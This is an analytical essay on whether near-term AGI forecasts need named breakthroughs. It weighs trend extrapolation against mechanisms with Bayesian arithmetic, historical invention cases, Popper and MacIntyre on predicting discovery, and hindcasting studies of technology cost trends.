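# Do near-term AGI forecasts need named breakthroughs, or are trends enough?

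## The objection and the forecasts it is aimed at

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. It does not exist yet, and forecasters disagree by decades about when it will. A near-term forecast puts substantial probability on AGI within about five years. Such forecasts rely heavily on test scores and the length of the tasks that AI can finish, both of which have risen quickly and fairly steadily for years. Critics reply that AGI requires discoveries that nobody has made or can even describe, and that forecasts that omit them deserve less trust.

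The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued both sides. In a 2025 episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he asked the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu why the full automation of remote work should take another thirty years, when chatbots had become models that could reason within about two years. The models also wrote better code than Patel, who had studied software engineering. One of the guests answered that many people share this intuition and extend the trend lines to 2027 or 2030, which the guest thought too bullish. By December Patel had doubts himself. AI companies were then paying suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that this effort would be doomed if a machine that learns as people do were really close. On this view, AGI requires the discovery of a new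 way of learning, so extending current trends is not enough.

### How present AI is built

The leading systems are large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the network predicts what comes next in a text, the prediction is compared with the real text, and the parameters are adjusted to reduce the error. After trillions of these corrections, the network has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of problem-solving, since all of these help it predict text. Developers usually measure the result by pretraining loss (or log-perplexity), which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen.

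A model that has only been pretrained continues text, often uselessly. Reinforcement learning trains it to answer questions by grading its replies and making the well-graded kind more likely. For the chatbots of 2022, people did the grading by picking the more helpful replies. In 2024, a version for problems with checkable answers, mostly mathematics and code, began to work well. The model writes out a chain of reasoning, a program checks the final answer, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct one. The correct chains then become training material for the next model.

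Such a model can also use computing power while it answers. It may write thousands of words of reasoning before it replies, or attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the most common answer. With tools, a memory and the ability to act in a loop, it becomes an agent that can carry out a task of many steps. Scores on GPQA, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer, show how much the added reasoning mattered. OpenAI's GPT-4 did little better than guessing in 2023. In 2024 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an existing model to reason, and it scored 70%, about the same as people with doctorates in the field.

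Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power and data with broadly the same method. From the start of the deep learning era around 2010 to early 2025, the computation used to train leading models grew more than fourfold a year. Researchers found that multiplying computing power reduced loss by a fairly predictable amount. They called this pattern a scaling law, but it is an observed regularity and is not guaranteed to hold.

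The jump on GPQA did not come from scaling in this sense, because the method changed. A breakthrough is a new idea or method without which progress would stall or fall short of the goal. More computing power and routine refinement do not count. A paradigm is a basic approach to building AI, such as large language models, within which many smaller improvements take place. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog essay on this dispute, lists the landmarks on the way to present systems: neural networks in the 1950s, networks of several layers in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer (the network design inside language models) in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and chains of reasoning in 2024. These vary widely in size, from the transformer, which started a paradigm, to training on human feedback, which improved an existing one.

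People on both sides can list what present AI lacks. Patel, who had come to accept a near-term forecast by November 2026, still held that AI was worse than people at almost everything. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, but cannot edit his videos. He also said that people master an unfamiliar video game far faster than AI does. Slow learning is a named obstacle, meaning a shortcoming that AI would have to overcome to become AGI, stated without a known remedy. A named breakthrough is a remedy described well enough that people could start building it today. Much of the confusion in the dispute comes from treating a list of obstacles as a list of breakthroughs, or from taking the lack of a known remedy as proof that an obstacle is hard to overcome.

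### Trends, mechanisms and the two views

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by continuing its past rate of change, without modelling each cause. In AI, the quantity forecasters most often extrapolate is the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the time horizon of the best systems rose from a few seconds in 2020 to almost an hour in 2024. Forecasters who extended that trend in early 2025 got a time horizon of several weeks by 2028, without having to say which advances would make this possible.

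A mechanism is an account of what causes the progress and what would have to happen for it to continue. For example, reinforcement learning improves the skills whose results a computer can check, so AI will advance wherever companies can write such checks. This account predicts fast progress in programming but gives no reason to expect the same in work that nobody can grade quickly, a distinction the time-horizon line cannot represent.

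The terms "outside view" and "inside view" are a poor match for the choice between trend and mechanism, though forecasters often use them to describe it. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo set out the two terms in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). An outside view is a forecast based on the record of similar cases, while an inside view is based on the details of the case at hand. Their example was a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum. The members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The team took eight years to finish.

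Since then people have stretched "outside view" to cover almost any forecast that avoids detail, including deference to experts and gut feeling. Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, criticized this in his 2021 essay "Taboo 'Outside View'" and advised people to name the method they mean instead. That advice applies to AI forecasts, because extrapolating from AI's past test scores involves no comparison with similar cases. An outside view in Kahneman and Lovallo's sense would require checking how often such trends continued in other technologies.

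### Two arguments, premise by premise

The objection runs as follows.

1. AGI needs breakthroughs beyond present methods.
2. Nobody can now name them.
3. Unnamed breakthroughs are unlikely to arrive within a few years.
4. So near-term forecasts deserve less confidence.

Some versions of the claim that AGI needs something new are stronger than others. Two of its best-known defenders are Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. According to Astral Codex Ten, LeCun thinks the first AGIs may still be deep learning systems, though not language models, while Marcus expects that deep learning will have to be combined with something else. More remains to be discovered if more of the current approach has to be replaced.

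Even the strong version of the objection does not settle when AGI will arrive. Someone could accept that AGI needs a new paradigm, have no idea what it is, and still think it might turn up in 2028. To count against a near date, the objection also has to assume that unnamed breakthroughs take a long time. That is a claim about how often discoveries happen, which one can study without knowing what the next discovery will be. Astral Codex Ten's essay disputes this assumption. It grants for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is needed, then uses the age of the existing ones to estimate a one-in-four chance of the next within three to five years.

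Kokotajlo also accepts part of the objection. In a November 2026 conversation with Erdil, hosted by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he granted that current systems have limitations, such as needing too much data. He did not propose a fix, but he expects these limits to "melt away" once AI does the research.

The rival argument has the same form.

1. AI has kept progressing through earlier breakthroughs that nobody had named beforehand.
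2. It will probably go on doing so.
3. Progress that continues at this pace leads to AGI within a few years.
4. So a near-term forecast can stand without a list of named breakthroughs.

The favourite example is from 2024, when many observers thought that chatbots had stalled, and then reinforcement learning on checkable problems started to work and scores climbed again. Astral Codex Ten's essay generalises from such episodes that a new paradigm tends to take over when the old one stops turning computing power into results, so the trend continues from about where it was. This is a reason to expect the trend to continue, but it rests on a handful of cases from a single field, during a period when funding and the number of researchers were growing rapidly.

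The step from continued progress to AGI gets less attention than it should. AI's test scores can rise for years without AI getting closer to AGI if the tests measure the wrong thing. Suppose AI becomes able to complete month-long programming tasks but still cannot learn an unfamiliar job from a colleague. The trend would have held, but the forecast would have failed, and the critic would have been right that a discovery was missing. The near-term forecaster therefore needs the trend both to continue and to lead to AGI. The critic has to show that the missing discoveries are necessary and that they will take a long time to make.

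### What "less confidence" means

Critics who make this objection call for less confidence in the forecasts, which can mean two things. They may want to move probability to later dates, or to spread it over more dates, both earlier and later, around the same centre.

Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2027 puts the median date for AGI three years away, at the end of 2029. The forecast is a bell curve over the logarithm of the waiting time, so no probability falls in the past. If about two-thirds of the probability lies within a factor of two of the median, between one and a half and six years away, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 66%. If the median stays the same but the curve is wider, with about two-thirds of the probability within a factor of four, between nine months and twelve years away, the chance drops to 58%.

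The same method can be applied to a forecast with its median at the end of 2060, thirty-four years away. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is then about 0.1% with the narrow curve and 6% with the wide one, some sixty times as much.

The probability is Φ(ln(*t*/*m*)/*s*), where *t* is the time to the deadline, *m* is the median wait, *s* is the spread (the logarithm of that factor of two or four) and Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. As *s* grows, the fraction inside the brackets shrinks towards zero and the probability moves towards one half, from above if the median falls before the deadline and from below if it falls after. Widening the spread alone therefore never takes the first forecaster's chance of AGI by 2030 below 50%. Moving the median has a much larger effect. With the original narrow spread, moving it from three years away to eight lowers the probability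 from 66% to 16%.

Being unable to name the breakthroughs is a form of ignorance, and ignorance alone justifies a wider distribution over AGI dates. That is a small problem for near-term forecasters and a bigger one for confident sceptics. To justify a later median, critics need evidence that unnamed breakthroughs arrive slowly.

### The forecasts in late 2026

The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) judged that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They moved their dates earlier mainly because METR had estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Similar reasoning changed Patel's forecast. Earlier in the year Patel would have said that superintelligence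 was most of a decade away, but by mid-November Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected it by 2030.

Larger groups give later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, reports that central estimates on prediction markets were in the 2030s in early 2026. It also gives the results of a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts.

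| Forecaster | Date | Event forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| Patel, November 2026 | By 2030 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field |
| Ege Erdil, speaking to Patel, November 2026 | Median 2040 | Full automation |
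| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Median 2047 | Machines that outperform humans at every task |

All of these events demand more than AGI as defined at the start, which requires human-level performance on only *most* cognitive work, so each forecaster's date for AGI itself should be the same or earlier. The survey is also three years old and predates reasoning models. The previous survey, conducted a year before, put the median thirteen years later than this one did.

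The choice of definition alone can change a forecast by decades. The researchers who gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to adopt the machines. Sarma and colleagues say that different wordings of a single definition can shift the answers by another ten to fifteen years. They add that people with the same training and the same data still reach very different conclusions.

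Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosion of AI progress would yield systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought the gap fairly small. Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, doubts that better AI can keep improving itself for long with a fixed stock of computers and data. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that progress will speed up a great deal.

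## What it shows that nobody can name the breakthrough

A critic can argue that nobody being able to name the breakthrough is evidence that AGI is far off, because somebody could describe the decisive idea by now if it were only a few years from working. How much this argument should change a forecast depends on how often people can describe a breakthrough several years before it works.

### How far a missing name moves a forecast

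Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. In its odds form,

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Here the observation is that nobody can name the breakthrough, and the hypotheses are that AGI arrives within five years ("near") and that it does not.

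Suppose a forecaster gives near-term AGI a 40% chance, which is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Suppose also that the chance that nobody could name the breakthrough is 80% if AGI is near and 95% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 80/95, or 0.84, so the fact that nobody can name it lowers the odds to 0.56 and the forecast to 36%. A critic might put the two chances at 30% and 90%. The ratio is then one third, which lowers the odds to 0.22 and the forecast to 18%.

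The same figures determine how far the forecast would have to rise if somebody did name the breakthrough.

| Name missing if AGI is near | Name missing if it is not | Forecast without a name | Forecast with a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 36% | 73% |
| 30% | 90% | 18% | 82% |

A critic who wants to cut the forecast from 40% to 18% must therefore be ready to raise it to 82% if somebody publishes a workable description of the breakthrough. I expect few critics would go that far, and those who wouldn't should make a smaller cut.

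Nearly all of the gap between 36% and 18% comes from different estimates of the chance that nobody can name the breakthrough even though AGI is near. Swapping the 95% and the 90% moves either result by only about a point. The dispute is therefore about lead time, meaning how far in advance people can describe a breakthrough before it works. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next five years, and people always describe the breakthrough one year ahead, the name will be missing today in 80% of the near cases. With a lead of three and a half years, it will be missing in 30% of them. Lead time also affects which years become less likely. If a description usually comes a year ahead, its absence today is strong evidence against AGI next year but hardly any evidence against AGI in four years.

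The calculation so far assumes that AGI needs a breakthrough. If half of the futures in which AGI is near need only scaling and refinement, nobody can name a breakthrough in that half, because none is needed. The critic's 30% then becomes 65%, and the forecast falls to about 33% instead of 18%.

Lowering a forecast because nobody can name the breakthrough can also count the same evidence twice. The 40% has to be what the forecaster believed before considering that fact. Kokotajlo knew that nobody had published a recipe for AGI when he gave his forecast, and he said openly that present systems have limits. Cutting his number again for the same fact would be a mistake unless he had ignored it. The correction is appropriate for someone who got to 40% only by extrapolating a trend.

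### Can anyone predict a discovery?

Some philosophers have argued that nobody could ever name a breakthrough in advance. Karl Popper made the best-known version of the argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was arguing against historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course, and Marx was his main example. Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no rational or scientific method can predict that growth, so nobody can predict the course of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates this with Thomas Malthus, who forecast mass starvation because he could not foresee how much better people would become at growing food.

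Popper thought the second premise almost obvious, since "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He also argued for it formally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* article, he held that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, and that the same must be true of a whole society.

Alasdair MacIntyre made the idea more concrete in *After Virtue* (1981). He argued that nobody could have predicted the invention of the wheel, because predicting it would have meant explaining what a wheel is, and anyone who could do that would already have invented it. MacIntyre called this "radical conceptual innovation", and The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* describes it as the first of his four sources of unpredictability in human affairs.

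These arguments show that nobody can know the content of a discovery before somebody makes it, but not that nobody can predict when discoveries will come. A patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year well enough to hire examiners, without knowing what any of the inventions will be. MacIntyre accepted predictions of this kind. According to *Notes on After Virtue* (2025), a reader's chapter-by-chapter summary, he listed statistical regularities among the things that make life predictable, even where nobody can explain them. Popper also conceded that his argument allows some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions.

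Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* adds two objections. First, people can have a general idea of what lies ahead before they know how to get there. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. Second, Popper's premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people do not yet know, then nobody knows it today, but that doesn't show that any particular forecast is wrong.

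Even the strongest version of the argument would not help a critic of near-term forecasts. If nobody can ever name a breakthrough in advance, the name will be missing whether or not AGI is near. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, and the forecast stays at 40%. Popper's premise would also count against anyone who is sure that AGI will not arrive before 2040, since that person is predicting that nobody will make certain discoveries for fourteen years.

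Popper doesn't help forecasters who rely on trends either. He distinguished laws, which hold universally, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions that produced them. He thought a trend needs an explanation before anyone can base an unconditional forecast on it. Rising AI test scores are a trend in this sense.

MacIntyre's wheel is also an unusual invention, because describing it is most of the work of inventing it. For many inventions, a working version comes long after the description. After physicists learned in early 1939 that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, they could describe a chain reaction, in which each split nucleus releases neutrons that split further nuclei. They did not produce one until December 1942. Outsiders have time to hear about an idea that needs a large plant, rare materials or years of testing, but very little time if a few people can try it on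 existing computers in a month. Most software ideas in AI can be tried that quickly, though the largest training runs take months and a great deal of hardware.

### Grind and insight

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala distinguished forecasts that assume AI will come from grind, meaning a great deal of work and money, from those that assume it needs insight, meaning new and unexpected ideas. People forecast grind fairly well. Outside managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take, and even video games, which involve much creative work, usually come out reasonably close to the announced date.

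It is much harder to predict when an insight will come. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Mathematicians seldom forecast when somebody will settle such a problem, and any forecast would need very wide error bars. Armstrong and Sotala thought AGI would be even harder to date if it needs insight, because mathematicians know what they have to prove for the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody knows what insights AGI is missing.

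They thought the difficulty would ease if several different insights might each be enough to produce AI, but they wanted good grounds for assuming this. Suppose four independent ideas each have a 20% chance of arriving within five years. If any one of them is enough for AGI, the chance of AGI in that time is 59%. If all four are needed, it is 0.2%. Someone who cannot name the ideas usually cannot say whether one would be enough or all are needed.

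Armstrong and Sotala most sharply criticized forecasters who reason straight from faster computers to AI. That argument is valid only if AI takes steady work and no new insight, and they found that forecasters often left this step out. Near-term forecasters today who extend a trend without asking what has produced it also need to show that no new insight is required.

Grind and insight overlap more than the labels suggest. Armstrong and Sotala call Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, perhaps the ultimate example of grind, because the efforts of many engineers average out to a predictable curve. But many of those engineers had new ideas, some of them surprising. A field can depend on insights and still progress smoothly if the insights are numerous and no single one is indispensable. A near-term forecaster has to believe that the insights AGI still needs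 are like this, while the critic has to believe that at least one of them is large and has no substitute.

### Flight and the chain reaction

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that great inventions often seem decades away until shortly before they arrive, even to their inventors. He collected the historical cases that people most often cite in this dispute. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and he supervised the first one in 1942. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933.

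All three men misjudged whether or when something would happen, but they differed a great deal in how well they could explain how it might happen.

Wilbur Wright recalled his remark in a 1908 speech. By 1901 people had known the outline of an aeroplane for about a century, with fixed wings for lift and a separate engine for thrust. Otto Lilienthal had made many glider flights in the 1890s, and the Wrights had already worked out how to steer by twisting the wings. So Wilbur could already name the method when he became discouraged. The obstacle was unexpected, as that summer's glider had produced much less lift than the published tables predicted. The brothers then tested small wings in a wind tunnel and obtained better figures.

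Fermi's case is similar. The physicist Leo Szilard later recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked what that meant, said ten percent. Fermi could describe the process, but he doubted that a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to keep it going. Experiments within a few months showed that it probably does.

Only Rutherford lacked a method. When he spoke in 1933, physicists could break up nuclei one at a time by firing particles at them, but this used far more energy than it released, and nobody discovered that uranium could be split until 1938. Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, but he knew of no element that would support one. The first reactor ran nine years after Rutherford's remark, so a 1933 prediction of a working reactor within five years would have been wrong.

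The best historical example for near-term forecasters, though they rarely mention it, is the nuclear reactor. In December 1937 Szilard had a patent on the general idea of a nuclear chain reaction, but nobody could say what to build a reactor from. Five years later one was running in Chicago. Two chemists in Berlin, who were not looking for a power source, made it possible when they found barium where they expected heavier elements, which was evidence that uranium nuclei had split.

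Yudkowsky's point was that not seeing how to do something feels much the same fifty years before it happens as two years before. He did not claim that "fifty years" always means two, since people also said that flight was decades away when it was. In terms of Bayes' rule, he was saying that not seeing how has a likelihood ratio close to one. That gives a forecaster a reason not to move much towards a late date, but no reason to move to an early one.

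### Goals that did not arrive

Essays quote the remarks of Wright, Rutherford and Fermi because events made them embarrassing. Nobody collects the remarks of people who correctly said that an invention was more than fifty years away. Inventions that did arrive are the right group for estimating how often nobody can name the breakthrough when arrival is near, but picking the surprising ones makes the estimate too high. And no collection of successes can show how often nobody can name the breakthrough when the goal is far off.

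AI also has a record of goals that stayed far off. In 1955 the organisers of a summer workshop at Dartmouth College proposed that ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on problems such as using language and forming concepts. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses the workshop as one of its five cases. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the participants, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but by 1985 they could not. When he made the prediction, he had programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles, but no method for vision, common sense or ordinary conversation.

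In their earlier paper, Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Fifteen had already failed by 2012, mostly ones made before AI funding and interest slumped in the 1980s and 1990s. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by other people. The failed predictions had much the same pattern. If the experts had known something about the missing steps, one would expect their dates to differ from those of journalists and amateurs, but the dates were similar.

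Fusion power is the other standard example. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that scientists would find a way to release fusion energy under control within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion plant supplies a power grid, even though researchers in the 1950s already had what looked like a named breakthrough. They had designs for machines that would hold the hot gas in a magnetic field, and they set out to build them, but they could not keep the gas stable for long enough.

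If people often publish convincing plans for goals that turn out to be distant, a named breakthrough is weaker evidence that the goal is near, and the lack of one is weaker evidence that it is far off. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 40% chance of near-term AGI and expects no named breakthrough in 60% of the cases where AGI is near. If false plans are rare, and no breakthrough is named in 95% of the cases where AGI is far off, the lack of one lowers the forecast to 30%. If false plans appear in 30% of the cases where AGI is far off, the forecast falls only to 36%.

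A reader can choose historical cases that support either conclusion. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) see the main debates about AI's future as disagreements about the history and future of technological change more than about the technologies themselves. The dispute over Wright and fusion fits that description well. The cases can still limit the range of reasonable answers, and AI's recent history can narrow it further.

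### Two advances in AI

The first language models had to be retrained for each new task. In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, could often pick up a task from a few examples written into its prompt, with no change to the parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. It removed an obstacle that many people had thought only a new kind of system could overcome.

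Researchers had named this ability as a goal long before. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues trained a small network specifically to learn new mathematical functions from examples while its parameters stayed fixed. But I know of nobody who wrote in 2015 that the ability would come from training a very large network to predict text. The first clear signs came in 2019, when OpenAI's GPT-2 translated a little French, badly, after seeing some example pairs. Brown and colleagues then built a model more than a hundred times larger, partly to find out whether the ability would grow. It did, so in 2015 there was no new idea to name, only an unpredicted result of more computing power.

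The reasoning models of 2024 have a longer published history. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, a method for training a language model on its own correct solutions. OpenAI used something close to it for the models it released in September 2024. In 2019, five years before that release, the closest precedent was a program that had mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. Some researchers hoped to do something similar with language, but nobody had a working description of how to do it.

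The table below applies the same five-year test to flight, the chain reaction and these two advances.

| Advance | What people had five years earlier | Name available? |
|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, 1903 | Gliders, and a powered model without a pilot | Largely |
| Chain reaction, 1942 | The general idea, but no suitable element | In part |
| In-context learning, 2020 | The goal, and small networks trained for it | No |
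| Reasoning models, 2024 | Success at Go, and language models that reasoned poorly | No |

If the chain reaction counts as half named, nobody could name the breakthrough in about 60% of these cases. Combined with 95% for the far-off cases, that gives the 30% forecast worked out above. Four famous examples are not a representative sample, and classifying flight or STaR differently would change the figure. Still, the table suggests the critic's 30% is too low for AI, where ideas have moved from paper to product in two or three years.

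The case of STaR also shows that "nobody can name the breakthrough" can mean only that the field hasn't agreed on it, even though somebody has named it. In 2022 a diligent reader could have found the recipe in the literature, but would also have found dozens of other proposals, such as models that check each other's answers or language models joined to older logical software, and had no reliable way to tell which would matter.

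The critics' cut to 18% combines a low figure that fits a loose meaning of "named" with an observation that fits a strict one. If "named" means that somebody has published a description, a low figure such as 30% is plausible for the chance that the name is missing when AGI is near. But in that sense it is far from clear that the name is missing now, because researchers have published many candidate remedies for AI's present weaknesses and one of them may be right. If "named" means that most experts agree on the remedy, the name is certainly missing today. But it was also missing in 2022, and it would usually be missing a few years before a success, so the figure should be 80% or higher.

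### What the laboratories know

Outsiders also learn of an idea later than the people working on it. Yudkowsky argues that the date of an invention depends on the most advanced knowledge in a field, while most people estimate it from the average knowledge. Fermi had stopped doubting that a chain reaction was possible well before his reactor ran at the University of Chicago, but most of the world first heard of atomic weapons when one destroyed Hiroshima.

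Reasoning models followed this pattern on a smaller scale. In November 2023 Reuters reported that some people at OpenAI thought an internal project, Q*, might be a breakthrough. The public got the first model ten months later, and even then people were slow to recognize what had changed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that headlines in the autumn of 2024 declared scaling dead because larger pretraining runs were bringing disappointing gains. By then companies had begun to move computing power into reasoning, which for a time gave comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, used less computing power for pretraining than the model before it.

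This kind of secrecy weakens the critic's evidence. The critic assumes that a description exists 70% of the time when AGI is near and 10% of the time when it is not. If the public hears of only half of these descriptions, it will have no name for the breakthrough 65% of the time when AGI is near and 95% of the time when it is not. The forecast then falls from 40% to 31%, rather than to the critic's 18%. An employee with full access to a leading laboratory could justify the larger cut to 18%, because that person would know if the laboratory had a description. Outsiders cannot treat secrecy as evidence that a breakthrough exists, because a laboratory with nothing to hide looks much the same from outside.

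### Obstacles without remedies

Much of the criticism in this debate is about things that AI still does badly. These obstacles are separate evidence from the lack of a known remedy, and they need their own likelihood ratio. The existence of obstacles is weak evidence, since every unfinished technology has some until the end. The Wrights' glider had too little lift two years before their first powered flight. An obstacle is stronger evidence when it has persisted for a long time despite a lot of effort. Fusion researchers have struggled to confine hot gas for seventy years with large budgets. Anyone who cited the persistence of that problem in 1975 as a reason to forecast a late date was right, and did not need to know whether a remedy existed.

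A method can also remove an obstacle it wasn't designed to remove, as larger models did with the need to retrain for each task. So critics who point to an obstacle, such as the slow learning Patel complains of, should also predict how long it will last. Yudkowsky once asked for such a prediction from a panel of well-known AI researchers who had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years.

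After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in which a program must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Programs at the time got 50 to 60% right, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90% in two years. A few months later a paper reported up to 70%. In 2019 a language model with some additional training but no special machinery for common sense reached 90%, while the dishwasher task remained unsolved for much longer.

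## How well trends have predicted other technologies

Of the two researchers who answered Yudkowsky, one picked an obstacle that was overcome within a few years and the other picked one that lasted. It is hard to predict how long a single obstacle will last, but forecasting the pace of a whole field can be easier because that pace depends on many advances and the surprises partly cancel out. Economists and engineers have tested such forecasts in other industries, where records go back decades.

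### Why a total is easier to forecast than its parts

Suppose a company has 25 independent research projects, each equally likely to yield nothing or 2 units of improvement. The average yield of one project is 1 unit. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is also 1 unit, or 100% of the forecast. For all 25 projects, the forecast is 25 units. The standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of projects, so it is √25 × 1 = 5 units, or 20% of the forecast. The total will land between 16 and 34 units about 96% of the time, even though nobody can say in advance which projects will succeed.

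The advantage shrinks if the projects depend on one idea. Suppose that all 25 need the same new material, which has an 80% chance of working, and that if it works, each project yields 0 or 2.5 units with equal chance. The average total is still 25 units, but the standard deviation rises to about 14 units, or 55% of the average. Adding projects barely helps, because there is always a 20% chance that the material fails and every project yields nothing. Even with a thousand projects, the standard deviation would be 50% of the average, against 3% if they were independent. Critics of near-term forecasts picture AGI in much this way, with the missing discovery in place of the material.

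Real industries also deliberately keep their progress steady. A single technique usually improves slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all, following an S-shaped curve. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the price of reading DNA, explains that Moore's law is the sum of many such curves, each from a different innovation. Chip makers planned their research around Moore's law. When people expect one technique to stop improving, they can move money to its successor, which keeps overall progress closer to its trend than chance would if the projects were independent.

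### Tests on cost records

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They used hindcasting to compare six formulas for predicting costs. They fitted each formula only to data from before a chosen past year, then compared its forecast with what happened.

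Two simple formulas forecast costs almost equally well. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number ever produced doubles. Wright's law was slightly more accurate. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

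Errors grew steadily with how far ahead the forecasts were made. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error was about a factor of two after one decade and a factor of five after two decades.

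The two laws predicted costs about equally well because production usually grew exponentially too. When production grows by a fixed percentage each year, it doubles at regular intervals, so both laws predict the same costs. They differ when production stops growing, since Moore's law predicts that costs will keep falling at the old rate, while Wright's law predicts that the fall will slow. Nagy and colleagues had few such cases, because production in their data rarely dropped much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their agreement is little reassurance that a forecast is right. It is similarly hard to tell whether AI progress depends on time or on money and computing power, because both of those have grown over time.

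Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the error bars on such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock that later years do not undo. If the shocks have standard deviation *K*, and the forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes, the typical error after *τ* years is

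*K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The *τ* is there because shocks pile up, and the *τ*²/*m* because the forecaster has estimated the drift imperfectly.

Farmer and Lafond tested this with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each based on only five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with distance as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because years of fast progress tended to follow one another. The model fitted once they allowed for that. They found no clear bias up to 11 years ahead, but further out, real progress tended to be a little slower than forecast.

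Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. The relationship that Farmer and Lafond found implies that if a technology's cost halves every year, the standard deviation of its yearly changes in log cost, *K*, would be about 0.55. If shocks are correlated from year to year, a five-year forecast based on five yearly changes would typically miss by about three years' worth of progress, so a forecaster who expected five years' worth should not be surprised to get two or eight. The chance of no progress at all would be about 6%. Near-term AGI forecasts also look about five years ahead, and the trends they extrapolate are at least this steep.

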